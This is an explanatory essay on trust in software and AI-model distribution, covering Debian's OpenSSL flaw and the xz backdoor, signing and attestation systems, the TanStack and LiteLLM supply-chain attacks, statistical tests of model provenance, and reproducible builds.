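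The flaw added urgency to an existing effort to make Debian's patches easier to read. Many packages combined all their changes to upstream in one large file. In *The secret plan behind the “3.0 (quilt)” Debian source package format*, Hertzog (2010) describes a format that stores each change separately. He began designing it in January 2008, before the flaw became public. A third of Debian's source packages used it by October 2010, and most did by August 2012. Joey Hess, another developer, proposed going further and treating every difference from upstream as a bug, so that packagers would have to track each one. Corbet (2008) reports in *Debian contemplates patch management* that some of Hess's colleagues thought this would create pointless paperwork.

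Separate patches make it easier for upstream developers to find a bad change, but somebody who understands the code still has to read them. Cox suggested that Debian assign an engineer to learn OpenSSL and similar programs and review local changes to them.

### The xz backdoor

In the OpenSSL case, a packager broke sound upstream code. In 2024, by contrast, a maintainer of xz, a compression program and library that many Linux systems use, sabotaged a release, and Debian's packagers distributed it.

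*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless improvement to the project. Lasse Collin, who had maintained xz for years as an unpaid hobby, accepted several more. In spring 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained that he worked too slowly and urged him to hand over control. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Kumar and Ens used email addresses that appeared nowhere else online, so someone probably invented both identities to pressure him.

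By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly. They published their first release in March 2023 and took control of the project's website in January 2024. On 24 February 2024 they released version 5.6.0, which contained a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on some machines through the ssh server. Debian added it to its development version, unstable, two days later, and to its testing version on 5 March. Near the end of March, more people with no other online history asked Debian to adopt a newer release, 5.6.1, and Debian did so on 27 March.

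Andres Freund, a database programmer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor the next day. He had noticed that ssh logins were using too much processor time and that Valgrind was reporting errors in xz's library. He wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that he had first suspected Debian's package. Debian went back to older code the day he discovered the backdoor, before his public warning on 29 March. The backdoor never reached Debian's stable release.

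The attacker put some of the malicious code in test files that reviewers did not expect to be able to read. Another part was in the release archive but not in the public repository, where people normally review changes. A commenter on LWN pointed out that no tool existed to check whether a release matched its repository, and that overworked maintainers rarely have time to ask how a contributor made a test file. Debian tells its sponsors to confirm that their archive matches the one upstream published, but the malicious archive would have passed this check because upstream had published it.

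Debian's own changes also helped the attacker. The ssh server doesn't normally use xz. Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora had patched it to notify systemd, another part of the system, when it was running, and the library they used for this loaded xz. Arch and Gentoo had not made this change, so their ssh servers were not exposed in this way. Solar Designer (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that within weeks the ssh server's developers had written the same feature without that library. Distributions could then drop their patch, which upstream had not previously had to consider.

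Debian's identity checks would have made things harder for Jia Tan, who would have needed to show ID to two members in person. But Debian checks only its own packagers, and upstream projects choose their own maintainers. A government or criminal group could also send a real person with a valid passport. Useful contributions were harder to fake, but Jia Tan did make them.

### When a package carries upstream's name

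Even an honest packager can damage the original project's reputation. The OBS Studio project, which makes a program for recording and streaming video, got into a dispute with Fedora over this in early 2025. Its developers published an official version on Flathub, a large app store for Linux. Fedora built its own version in the same format, and its software centre offered that one to many users by default. Fedora's version had faults that the official one did not, and users who thought they were using the official program complained to the OBS developers.

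Joel Bethke of OBS asked Fedora to remove its version of the program or make clear who had produced it. In February, after several weeks without a solution, he demanded that Fedora stop using the OBS name and logo, and raised the possibility of legal action. Some Fedora contributors replied that the official version relied on a set of shared libraries that no longer received security updates. The OBS developers had kept the old set because a newer version caused problems in their program. People from the two projects then talked, and OBS withdrew the demand.

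Fedora had a reasonable concern about security, but this didn't justify giving users a worse program without telling them who had built it. The confusion also delayed repairs, since the OBS developers received reports of faults that only Fedora could fix. Open-source licences generally give developers no control over how others package their programs. A programmer commenting on Corbet's article in 2008 complained similarly that Debian hadn't updated its package of their code since August 2005. OBS had more influence because it could object to the use of its name.

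### Rebuilds that promised to be the same

Some derivatives attract users by promising to change as little as possible. Red Hat sells support subscriptions for Red Hat Enterprise Linux, and for years it published the source code of its packages. Other groups removed Red Hat's trademarks, compiled the code and gave away the result. The best known of these rebuilds was CentOS Linux. Red Hat later took over the project, and in December 2020 it announced that it would discontinue CentOS Linux. AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux started as replacements in 2021. Both aimed to match Red Hat's product, even its bugs. This close match mattered to people running software certified only for Red Hat.

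On 21 June 2023 Red Hat stopped publishing the source packages for its finished releases. Customers still received them, and the public could still get the code of CentOS Stream, from which Red Hat develops its next release. Red Hat's Mike McGrath argued that people who only rebuilt the code added nothing of value and threatened the companies that paid for the work. Many open-source developers objected, partly because Red Hat's contracts allowed it to end the subscription of a customer who passed the source on.

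Rocky Linux kept its promise to match Red Hat and said it could get the source through Red Hat's public container images and rented cloud machines. AlmaLinux gave up exact matching in July 2023. It now promises that programs made for Red Hat will run on it, but it can fix bugs on its own schedule. In spring 2024, it released a fix for a serious Linux kernel flaw, CVE-2024-1086, before Red Hat did.

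Users of an exact rebuild mainly have to trust the rebuilder's accuracy, because Red Hat decides what to change. AlmaLinux users also have to trust AlmaLinux's judgment, but may get repairs sooner. People who convert AI models likewise have to choose whether to copy a mistake in the original or correct it. In January 2025 Daniel and Michael Han, whose company Unsloth publishes quantized models, found errors in the files that programs use to prepare text for Microsoft's Phi-4. They corrected the errors in their own copies and reported them. The repackaged model was better than the official one for a short time, until Microsoft adopted the fixes.

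### Who converts and fine-tunes models

Hugging Face requires much less of people who publish models than Debian requires of its packagers. Anyone can open an account with an email address and upload a model the same day. Nobody has to recommend them, test their knowledge or review their first upload. Hugging Face marks some organisations as verified, which helps users find the real account of a company such as Meta. It also scans files for malware. Neither check shows whether a fine-tune gives good answers or whether a conversion went wrong.

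Users therefore rely on the publisher's reputation, which they can judge partly from the account's earlier models, its followers, and each model's discussion page, where people report problems. These pages are a little like Debian's bug tracker, except that the model's owner can turn them off. Download counts are prominent but hard to interpret. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, including automated ones, so a company that repeatedly loads a model on many servers can add far more downloads than a person who tests it carefully. People can also keep downloading software with a familiar name long after better alternatives exist, as OpenOffice's download figures showed.

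A few accounts do much of the conversion work. The three groups that Longpre and colleagues found behind more than a fifth of recent downloads are not fully independent. Many of the GGUF files from lmstudio-community are credited to bartowski, a person who also publishes conversions under that name. Someone who converts hundreds of models learns which ones cause trouble, and bartowski usually states in the model cards which release of llama.cpp made the files, so users can tell whether a later correction affects them. But a mistake in that person's routine could affect many models at once.

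The work can also stop suddenly. In 2023 Tom Jobbins, known as TheBloke, was the main source of quantized models for people running them at home. He published thousands of them, often in several formats within a day or so of the original release, and received a grant from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. At the end of January 2024 he stopped uploading, apparently without announcing it. Others, including the accounts bartowski and mradermacher, soon took over most of the work on new models. He was easy to replace because the tools were free and the original weights were still available.

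Three months after TheBloke stopped publishing, llama.cpp's developers corrected how it splits text, so people had to regenerate many GGUF files. DeepSeek's coding models were among those affected, and TheBloke's copies of them stayed as they were. Debian would have looked for a new maintainer and released the corrected package under the same name. On Hugging Face, only the account's owner can replace its files, so users had to notice the problem and find another publisher themselves.

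### When a derived model's claims were false

A fine-tuner's claims about a model's abilities can also be wrong. On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the AI writing company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, calling it the best open model in the world. He described it as a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that had learned to notice and correct its own mistakes. Sahil Chaudhary's company, Glaive, had produced the training data. Shumer reported scores of 89.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 79.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model quickly became one of the most popular on Hugging Face.

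Within days the testing company Artificial Analysis reported that the published weights did worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and replaced the files, but doubts remained. He also gave some testers access to a version on a private server, which scored better. Users then found signs that the server was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude, which Chaudhary denied. Others compared the published weights with Meta's and concluded that the model was based on the older Llama 3.

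Shumer apologised on 10 September. In October Chaudhary published an explanation, the weights, the training data and the test code. He had found a bug in the code that inflated some scores, and his corrected result on MATH was about 71%. His new scores on several other tests, including MMLU, were close to those announced. This supports part of the original claim, but people who downloaded the model in its first week could not have obtained those results from the files they had.

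Shumer was using his real name and had a company to protect. That did not prevent the problem, but it meant that people knew whom to question. Outsiders discovered the failure quickly because they had the weights and the claim was easy to test. They would have had much more trouble checking a claim that a model was safe for an unusual medical use with no standard test.

### What a good record predicts

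A publisher's record is most useful when the next release resembles the previous ones. Suppose someone has converted 30 models and users have found no serious faults. If every conversion has the same chance *p* of a fault, the chance of 30 good ones in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This is still 5% when *p* is about 10%, so the record can't confidently rule out a fault in one of every ten conversions. After 1,000 good conversions, the value of *p* that gives a 5% chance falls to about 0.3%. A prolific converter's record can therefore be strong evidence, much stronger than the record of a fine-tuner with four popular models.

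The calculation is valid only if users would have found the faults. They notice quickly if a converted model produces gibberish, but may miss a small decline in one language or a weaker refusal. Debian's OpenSSL package produced weak keys for months while its record appeared clean. Past releases are also weaker evidence about a model with a new design, because the conversion tool may be new too. Fine-tunes vary even more, and a person who has made several good models for writing fiction may know little about medical data.

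The assumption of a constant chance of failure does not hold for someone like Jia Tan. An attacker who needs people's trust has good reason to do good work until the malicious release. A long record may also make an account more attractive to attack or imitate. A good record still helps with ordinary mistakes because it shows that the publisher has been careful before and has something to lose, but it cannot replace a check of the particular file.

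How a publisher has handled mistakes is often better evidence than a spotless history. Useful signs include replacing faulty files promptly, explaining what went wrong, recording which tools it used and sending corrections upstream. These predict whether users will get help if the publisher's next model is faulty, though perhaps not how likely a fault is.

Users can also wait before installing a new release. Debian's stable users avoided the xz backdoor because the sabotaged version spent about a month in unstable and testing without reaching them. Waiting a week would have spared people most of the confusion over Reflection 70B. But waiting only helps if someone else is looking for the fault. The OpenSSL flaw passed through the same Debian stages and reached the stable version in 2007.

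## Confirming who released a file and what it descends from

A publisher's good record helps a user only if the file came from that publisher. Debian's users can't assume this, because they usually download packages from mirrors, which are servers where universities, companies and volunteers keep copies of Debian's archive. Debian vets mirrors much less carefully than it vets packagers. In 2008 Justin Cappos and other researchers at the University of Arizona rented a server, invented a company and an administrator, and persuaded Debian and four other distributions to list the server as a mirror. Thousands of computers contacted the mirror, including some government and military computers.

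### How apt checks a package

Debian's package tool, apt, can detect most tampering by a mirror because one signature covers the whole archive. Debian's servers compile packages from the source code that packagers upload. They then write indexes listing the size and hash of every package, and a Release file listing the hashes of the indexes. Debian signs the Release file with its archive key, and every Debian installation includes the public key for checking the signature. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that apt therefore accepts only packages that Debian built from a vetted packager's source.

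Suppose a user tries to install `hello`, a small demonstration program. The genuine package has a hash beginning 3f9a, but a malicious mirror has replaced it with a package whose hash begins b071. apt confirms that the signature on the Release file is valid and that the index matches the hash given there. The index lists 3f9a for `hello`, but apt computes b071 from the downloaded package, so it doesn't install it. apt would also detect changes to the index or the Release file.

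| What the mirror serves | What happens |
|---|---|
| A changed package | The package's hash does not match the index |
| A changed package and a changed index | The index's hash does not match the Release file |
| A changed package, index and Release file | The signature on the Release file is invalid |
| An old but complete copy of the archive | Every hash and signature is valid |

Cappos was worried about the last row. A mirror that serves last year's archive can keep users on a version with a known flaw without forging anything. Debian now puts an expiry date in the Release files for its security updates, so apt rejects expired copies.

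The chain also depends on apt correctly comparing each file's hash with the index. In January 2019 the security researcher Max Justicz found a flaw in this check. One part of apt downloaded each file and reported its hash to another part, which made the comparison. A malicious mirror could insert a false report into this exchange, so apt would compare the index with a hash the attacker had supplied.

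### The Linux Mint break-in

Many projects post a hash next to the download link. This catches a damaged download, but it doesn't help if an attacker controls the page. On 20 February 2016, someone broke into the website of Linux Mint, a popular distribution, and changed the links for one edition to point to a copy with a backdoor. The attacker told the news site ZDNet that they had also replaced the posted hash with the hash of the malicious file. If so, a visitor who checked the download against the posted hash would have found a match.

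A signature is better here because an attacker would need the project's private key to forge one, and that key should not be on the web server. But a first-time visitor also has to find out which public key is the right one, and if they get it from the same page as the file, the attacker can replace both. Educated Guesswork notes that updates are easier to protect than first installations, since the installed program can already contain the public key needed to verify the next version.

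### Separate keys for separate jobs

An attacker who steals a project's only key can sign anything. The Update Framework (TUF) limits the damage by dividing the signing among several keys. It grew out of a 2010 paper by Justin Samuel, Nick Mathewson, Cappos and Roger Dingledine. TUF has four main roles, each with its own signed file.

| Role | What it signs | Attack it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role | An attacker keeps using a stolen key after the project discovers the theft |
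| Targets | The hash and size of each file that users may install | A mirror changes a file |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the targets lists | A mirror combines lists from different dates that never belonged together |
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot | A mirror hides new releases |

Every signed file has an expiry date. The timestamp file may expire within a day or so, while the root file may last for months. If a mirror keeps serving an old timestamp file, the user's program reports an error once that file expires. The program also records the version numbers it has seen and rejects lower ones, which prevents a mirror from returning the user to an older release.

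The timestamp key has to be on a connected server because it is used so often. An attacker who steals it can hide updates for a while but can't approve a malicious file, because that requires the targets key. The project can keep the root keys offline and require several people to sign. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, distributes its own keys through TUF and requires three of five root keyholders to approve a change. If each root key had an independent 1% chance of theft in a year, an attacker would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting at least three. The thefts might not be independent, since the same trick could work on several keyholders. The project can also carry on if two keyholders lose their keys.

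### From personal keys to short-lived certificates

Debian and TUF both depend on someone deciding which keys to trust. This is harder for programming-language registries, because they let anyone with an account publish a package. The largest include PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript. PyPI used to let publishers upload PGP signatures made with their own long-lived keys. It stopped accepting them in May 2023, after an audit of the signatures uploaded in the previous three years.

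The audit found about 50,000 signatures from 1,069 keys. Roughly 30% of the keys were not on the main public key servers, and many of the others had expired or had similar problems, so only 36% of the keys could support a meaningful check. Even if those usable keys had made all the signatures, the signatures would have covered just 0.3% of the files uploaded in that period. PyPI's standard installer, pip, never checked signatures, and users who checked one themselves had no official record of which key belonged to which package.

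Sigstore avoids long-lived personal keys. It usually works with an automated release workflow, a script that builds and publishes a new version on a service such as GitHub:

1. GitHub gives the workflow a token that identifies its repository and the script it is running.
2. The workflow creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore.
3. Sigstore returns a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that links the public key to the workflow.
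4. The workflow signs the file's hash and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that is designed so that nobody can quietly remove or change an entry.

A user can later check that the signature matches the file, that the log entry dates from the ten minutes when the certificate was valid, and that the certificate names the expected repository. The last check matters most, because an attacker can easily get a certificate for a repository of their own. A project can also monitor the public log for signatures made in its name by someone else.

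npm began accepting attestations made this way in April 2023, and PyPI made them generally available in November 2024. They record slightly different things. Nesbitt explains that npm's build attestation gives the source repository, the commit (a saved version of the code) and the workflow, while PyPI's usual attestation records which approved workflow uploaded the file. Both registries create attestations by default for most packages that use "trusted publishing", where the registry accepts uploads from a named workflow instead of from anyone with a stored password or token.

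Most packages still come without attestations. PyPI's review of 2025 reported attestations on 17% of that year's uploads, and more than 50,000 projects using trusted publishing. GitHub, which owns npm, counted about 3,800 projects with build attestations in September 2023, when npm had well over two million packages. The share on npm has probably grown since July 2025, when npm began creating attestations by default for trusted publishing.

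Few installers check the evidence that exists. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested 25 package managers by simulating a hacked registry that added malicious code to genuine packages. Only Go's package manager verified signatures by default. npm could do so with extra configuration, and pip's support was missing or incomplete. Eleven of the 25 detected the tampering without extra steps if the project had a lockfile from before the attack. A lockfile records the exact versions of the packages a project uses and often their hashes.

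In November 2026 PyPI instead began showing the evidence to people, in a new security tab on each project's page. The tab displays warnings if a release lacks the attestations that earlier releases had, or if its stated origin has changed (PyPI, 2026). The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, helped design it (*Clearer Security Signals*, 2026). The warnings should be useful against someone who has stolen a password and uploads a file from their own computer, but they are less useful if the attacker gains control of the project's normal release workflow.

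### Malicious releases with valid signatures

Attackers have done this several times. The first well-known case on PyPI was Ultralytics, a widely used image-recognition package, in December 2024. According to Nesbitt, the first malicious versions came from the project's own workflow and had valid attestations. The attacker later used a stolen token to upload more versions, which had no attestations. The attestations did not protect anyone who installed the first versions, but they helped investigators work out how the attacker had published each version.

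A registry's own signature gives even less protection against a stolen account. In September 2025, someone posing as npm support tricked the maintainer Josh Junon into giving away his login details and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. npm signs every package it accepts, so these versions had valid npm signatures, which showed only that npm was serving the file it had received.

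The clearest case of malicious releases with valid build attestations is the attack on TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 of its npm packages. According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for protecting software builds, the attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automated workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges. That code planted files in a cache that other workflows shared. When the release workflow loaded those files, they copied its identity token from memory and used it to sign and publish the packages.

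The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, workflow and main branch, so a user who checked all three would have accepted the packages. The one odd sign was that both workflow runs had ended in failure, because TanStack's tests found a problem after the packages had been published. Ordinary checking tools ignored this. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

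According to SLSA, which grades build systems by level, a Level 3 system would have stopped the TanStack attack because a build at that level can't alter another build's cache or read the signing key. That seems right, but npm's attestations normally meet only Level 2, which doesn't require this isolation. Isolation also doesn't help if the attacker can change what the release workflow is supposed to build, as happened to LiteLLM in October 2026.

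LiteLLM is a program that lets developers use more than 100 AI models through a single interface. Servers running it often hold the keys to a company's accounts with several AI providers, so it is an attractive target. Attackers had already published malicious versions in March 2026 with a stolen PyPI token. PyPI (2026) explained in its report on that attack how such malware spreads: it steals tokens from developers' machines, and the attackers use those tokens to compromise more packages. LiteLLM then announced a redesigned release process, with attestations that would let users "independently verify that a release came from us". Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, lists trusted publishing and signed container images among the protections it had adopted by October. (A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run.)

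*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a mistake in May, when an employee published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Colleagues quickly noticed and removed the file, but nobody revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account. The attacker then used that token to get two engineers' tokens.

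The attacker then changed the release workflow to take its code from another repository. The real one was `BerriAI/litellm`, and the attacker's was `Berri-AI/litellm` (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*). A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that even without this change, the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule.

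PyPI offered the malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, for less than two hours on 21 October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that it was downloaded about 49,000 times. Some of those downloads were automated copies, so the number of infected machines was probably lower. The malware ran whenever any Python program started, even one that didn't use LiteLLM, and it collected passwords and keys.

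LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" this version, so the malicious release had a genuine LiteLLM signature. That statement doesn't establish whether the files on PyPI also had a PyPI attestation, so TanStack is better evidence about attestations. In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with Sigstore's short-lived certificates. An attacker can no longer steal that key, but the change would not have prevented the October attack, because LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the release.

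Comparing the release with the public source code revealed the problem. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) compared the hash of each file in the source archive with LiteLLM's repository and found five files that differed. Four had a harmless extra line that also appeared in earlier genuine releases, and the fifth had a line telling the build tool to include a folder called "cook". No public commit contained that line or the folder.

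Users who had recorded the hashes of an earlier version were also safe. *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks* (Schütze, 2026) recommends recording hashes as well as version numbers, because PyPI lets publishers add files to a release for 14 days. An installer that checks recorded hashes will reject any new file, even if someone hacks PyPI. The user still has to decide when a new version is safe enough to record, and on 21 October a valid signature was not enough to justify recording one.

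### Signing a set of weight files

A large model is usually a folder of files. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has 30 files of weights on Hugging Face, along with settings and tokenizer files, which define how to prepare text for the model. Someone could alter the model's behaviour by changing any of these, so signing only the weights would not be enough.

OpenSSF's Model Signing project, which released version 1.0 of its software in April 2025, covers the whole folder. The program computes a hash for every file, puts the names and hashes in a list and signs the list. The publisher can sign with Sigstore, their own key or a company certificate. To check a model, a user's program recomputes the hashes and reports an error if a file has changed or is missing. By default, extra files also cause an error. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer helped develop the project.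 Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its catalogue.

Signing works well for exact copies. After Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a signature from Runway would have let users confirm that a re-upload was the same model, no matter who hosted it.

The original developer's signature does not work for a converted copy. A GGUF conversion of Llama 3.1 puts the weights in a new file, whose hash does not appear in any list that Meta could have signed. Quantizing the model also changes the weights themselves. Even a corrected copy fails the check, so a Microsoft signature would have failed on Unsloth's corrected copy of Phi-4 just as it would on a malicious one.

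The person who converts a model can sign the result, but the signature only shows who made it. They could also sign an attestation that gives the hash of the original, the version of the conversion tool, its settings and the hash of the result. If the conversion is repeatable, anyone can then check the attestation by running the conversion again and comparing the hashes. For a fine-tune, users would mostly have to trust the signer.

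A build attestation in SLSA's format can list any number of inputs with their hashes, so a merge of three models could list all three. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that existing attestation formats can't represent the ancestry of AI models, because a model may have several parents and several organisations may have worked on it, but this seems to overstate the formats' limits. The larger problem is that few people who publish derived models write attestations at all, and a single missing one leaves a gap in the record. If the maker of a fine-tune hasn't recorded which files they started from, the people who quantize it can't supply that information later.

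### Ancestry in Git and on model cards

Programmers have a much better record of where code came from. Most use Git, a program that stores a project's history as a series of commits. Each commit records the state of all the project's files at one moment, along with the author's name, the date, a message and the hash of the previous commit. Git computes each commit's hash from all of this. If someone alters a file in the first of 1,000 commits, the hashes of all 1,000 change.

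A fork made with Git starts with the same commits as the original. Anyone with both repositories can find the last commit they share and list every change either side has made since, without trusting the fork's description of itself. When Git combines two lines of work, the new commit includes the hashes of both parents, so descent from several parents can also be traced.

The record has gaps, though. Git accepts any author name that a programmer types in, unless the project requires signed commits. People can also rewrite the history, as LiteLLM's staff did in May when they replaced the commit containing the leaked key. The replacement commits have different hashes, but only people with an older copy can notice the change. A release may also contain files that were never in the repository, as happened in the xz attack.

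Hugging Face also stores models in Git repositories, so users can see when a publisher replaced a file. But a fine-tune normally starts in a new repository that shares no commits with its base model's. Only the uploader's entry on the model card links the two. The entry doesn't specify which version of the base model the uploader used, so even an honest one can be ambiguous if the base model's publisher has since corrected the files. A dishonest or mistaken uploader can name the wrong model, as seems to have happened with Reflection 70B, or leave the field empty.

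### Testing whether two models are related

Users worked out Reflection's likely base by comparing weights, and a statistical test can make such comparisons rigorous. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked whether two models' weights can show that they were trained from different random starting values. Their method relies on the fact that a network's internal units can be reordered without changing its output.

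If two models are unrelated, unit 17 in one has no special connection with unit 17 in the other, so shuffling one model's units should make no difference, on average, to how similar the two sets of weights are. Fine-tuning leaves the units in their original places, so a fine-tuned model closely resembles its base unless someone shuffles its units. A tester measures the similarity of the two models as published, then measures it again with, say, 99 shuffled copies of one of them. If the models are unrelated, the published version has only a 1 in 100 chance of being the most similar of the 100.

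This gives the test a known rate of false alarms, whatever data the developers used for training. Zhu and colleagues tried it on all 210 pairs of 21 published models and identified every related pair. The test still worked when a developer had fine-tuned one of the models for a long time.

Comparing more models produces more false matches. At a 1% false alarm rate, a tester would expect about two false matches among 210 unrelated pairs, and 20,000 when comparing a model of unknown origin with two million unrelated models on Hugging Face. A search that large needs a much stricter threshold. Stronger versions of the test can meet one because they combine evidence from many layers of the network, which gives extremely small p-values for real relatives.

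Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the basic test by shuffling the model's units before publishing it. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed another test, which feeds the same inputs to both models and pairs up the units that respond alike. It can also compare models of different sizes, and it identified which parts of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Its false-alarm rate has no mathematical guarantee, but in their experiments the rate was consistent with what a guaranteed test would produce.

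Both tests require the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes another that works on models people can only use through a website or app. The tester gives two models the same prompts, counts how often they choose the same next word, and compares the result with the rate for models known to be unrelated. In trials on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the derived models. The largest of those models had 4 billion weights, so the figures may differ for the much larger ones that many companies now use.

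A similarity score can't settle a dispute over a model's origin if its error rates are unknown. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, citing a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of their weights. Huawei denied it. The correlation means little unless one knows how often unrelated models with similar designs score as high.

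A positive result also doesn't show which model came first. Two fine-tunes of the same base will test as related even though neither came from the other, so the tester may need release dates or the base itself to work out what each model descends from.

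## Rebuilding a program to check the published copy

A release can have a valid signature and still contain code that isn't in its source. In 2020, attackers who had broken into SolarWinds put malware on the machine that compiled Orion, the company's network-monitoring program. When a build started, the malware replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Reviewing the code in the company's repository would not have revealed the backdoor.

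Orion isn't open source, but publishing the code would not have helped. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, points out that not even the people who compile a program really know whether it matches the published source. Reproducible builds let other people check by compiling the source themselves and comparing the results. If several unconnected machines all produce the published file from the source, tampering with only one of them cannot have changed the result.

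### How to rebuild a program

Suppose Debian's server compiled the `hello` package on 3 March, and a volunteer wants to check it in June. The volunteer needs exactly the same source, and the version number may not be enough to identify it. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported in October that Felix Moessbauer of Siemens had found several Debian source packages that appeared more than once in the archive of old versions, with the same name and version but different hashes.

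On PyPI, the volunteer would also have to work out which commit a release came from. Projects usually label the commit with the version number, but researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences found that relying on these labels failed for about 15% of 2,984 popular packages. Their tool, VCAligner, instead looks for the commit whose files match the release.

Next, the volunteer recreates the build environment. Two versions of a compiler may produce different machine instructions from the same line of code, so Debian's servers write a .buildinfo file for each build. It lists the exact version of every package installed for the build, some settings, and the hashes of the resulting files. A rebuilding program reads this file, downloads those package versions from Debian's archive and sets up a matching system.

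Even then, the results will differ if the build uses information that changes from one run to the next. Levsen names timestamps and build paths as the most common causes. If `hello` includes its build date in the manual, the March and June copies can't be identical. Debian therefore sets the variable SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH to the date of the package's latest changelog entry, and build tools that support it use this date instead of the current time. A compiler may also record the folder it worked in, such as `/home/anna/hello`, so the developers remove that path or always build in the same folder. Computers can also list a folder's files in different orders, which changes an archive made from them, so the build has to sort the files first.

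Some programs also come out differently for less obvious reasons, such as the number of processor cores, the time zone or the version of the running kernel. Some Rust programs deliberately include random bytes chosen during compilation, as a secret that makes a certain attack harder. A developer known as kpcyrd objected that distributions publish these compiled programs, so anyone can read the secret, which makes it a weak security measure (see the April 2026 report from Reproducible Builds).

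The volunteer then compiles the program and compares the hash of the result with that of Debian's package. A mismatch doesn't show what differs, so they run diffoscope, a tool that unpacks both packages, opens any archives inside them and displays the differences in a readable form. If the manual is dated 3 March in one package and 9 June in the other, the cause is probably harmless, but extra machine code would be much more worrying.

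A failed match is weak evidence of tampering if harmless mismatches are common. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues tested two rebuilding tools on 12,180 popular PyPI releases and found that they produced files identical to the published ones for only 15.4% and 19.1% of releases, according to Reproducible Builds (2026). A rebuild of the malicious LiteLLM release from its public code should have failed to match, but so would rebuilds of most genuine packages.

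Dietrich and colleagues therefore wrote a tool that uses fixed rules to ignore harmless differences. When the source was equivalent, it accepted 60.2% of the rebuilds from one rebuilding tool and 78.9% from the other. The remaining mismatches are more informative, but users have to trust the rules as well as the comparison.

### From Bitcoin to Debian

Bitcoin's developers were among the first to use reproducible builds as a defence against tampering. Anyone who altered their program could steal its users' money, and the developers did not want users to depend on one person's computer. From 2011, several of them compiled each release in identical virtual machines and published signed hashes of the results.

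The Tor Project adopted the method in 2013 for Tor Browser, which hides its users' locations. Mike Perry, who led the work, worried that a government could reach all the browser's users at once by attacking or pressuring whoever compiled it. If other people can repeat the build, a government gains less by coercing one developer.

Debian's developers discussed the idea at their conference in August 2013. Their task was harder because Debian includes tens of thousands of programs, written by people who had mostly never thought about the problem. In an early test that year, roughly a quarter of about 5,000 packages came out identical. Volunteers then worked through the causes and sent fixes to the upstream projects. Debian has tested packages continuously since 2015, and Levsen counts 4,347 reproducibility bugs fixed.

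In 2017 Debian's policy began to say that packages *should* build reproducibly. In tests, 93.2% of the packages in that year's stable release already did. The project made this a condition for most new packages on 9 May 2026. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian would no longer let new packages that couldn't be reproduced into its testing version, which becomes the next stable release. It would also block updates to packages that had been reproducible and no longer were. Older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now.

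### How much of Debian people can rebuild

Debian has two sets of results, and they answer different questions.

| | Test builds | Rebuilds of shipped packages |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers compare | Two new builds of their own | A new build and the package Debian distributes |
| Conditions | They deliberately vary things such as the clock and language settings | They copy the original build using its .buildinfo file |
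| Identical results for Debian 14 on ordinary PCs | 95.4% (June 2026) | 97.2% (May 2026) |
| Could the comparison reveal a hacked Debian build server? | No | Yes |

The figure for test builds comes from Reproducible Builds, which also found that 3.3% of packages differed between builds and 0.9% failed to compile. Test builds help find fragile packages before they cause trouble. But the testers never look at the file Debian distributes, so malware on Debian's server wouldn't affect their result. Gevers acknowledges that some people call the other test easy, but replies that it checks what matters to users, which is whether anyone can reproduce the programs they actually run.

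The rebuilds began in late 2024. By May 2026, they had reproduced 98.3% of the Debian 14 packages that work on any type of processor, and 91.6% of those compiled for RISC-V, a newer type. Debian 13, the stable version at the time, did slightly worse on ordinary PCs, at 95.6%. Its security updates reached only 82.7%, though the failures came from just 15 source packages. Users can also run debian-repro-status to check the packages on their own computer. In Levsen's example, nobody had reproduced 60 of the 2,268 packages.

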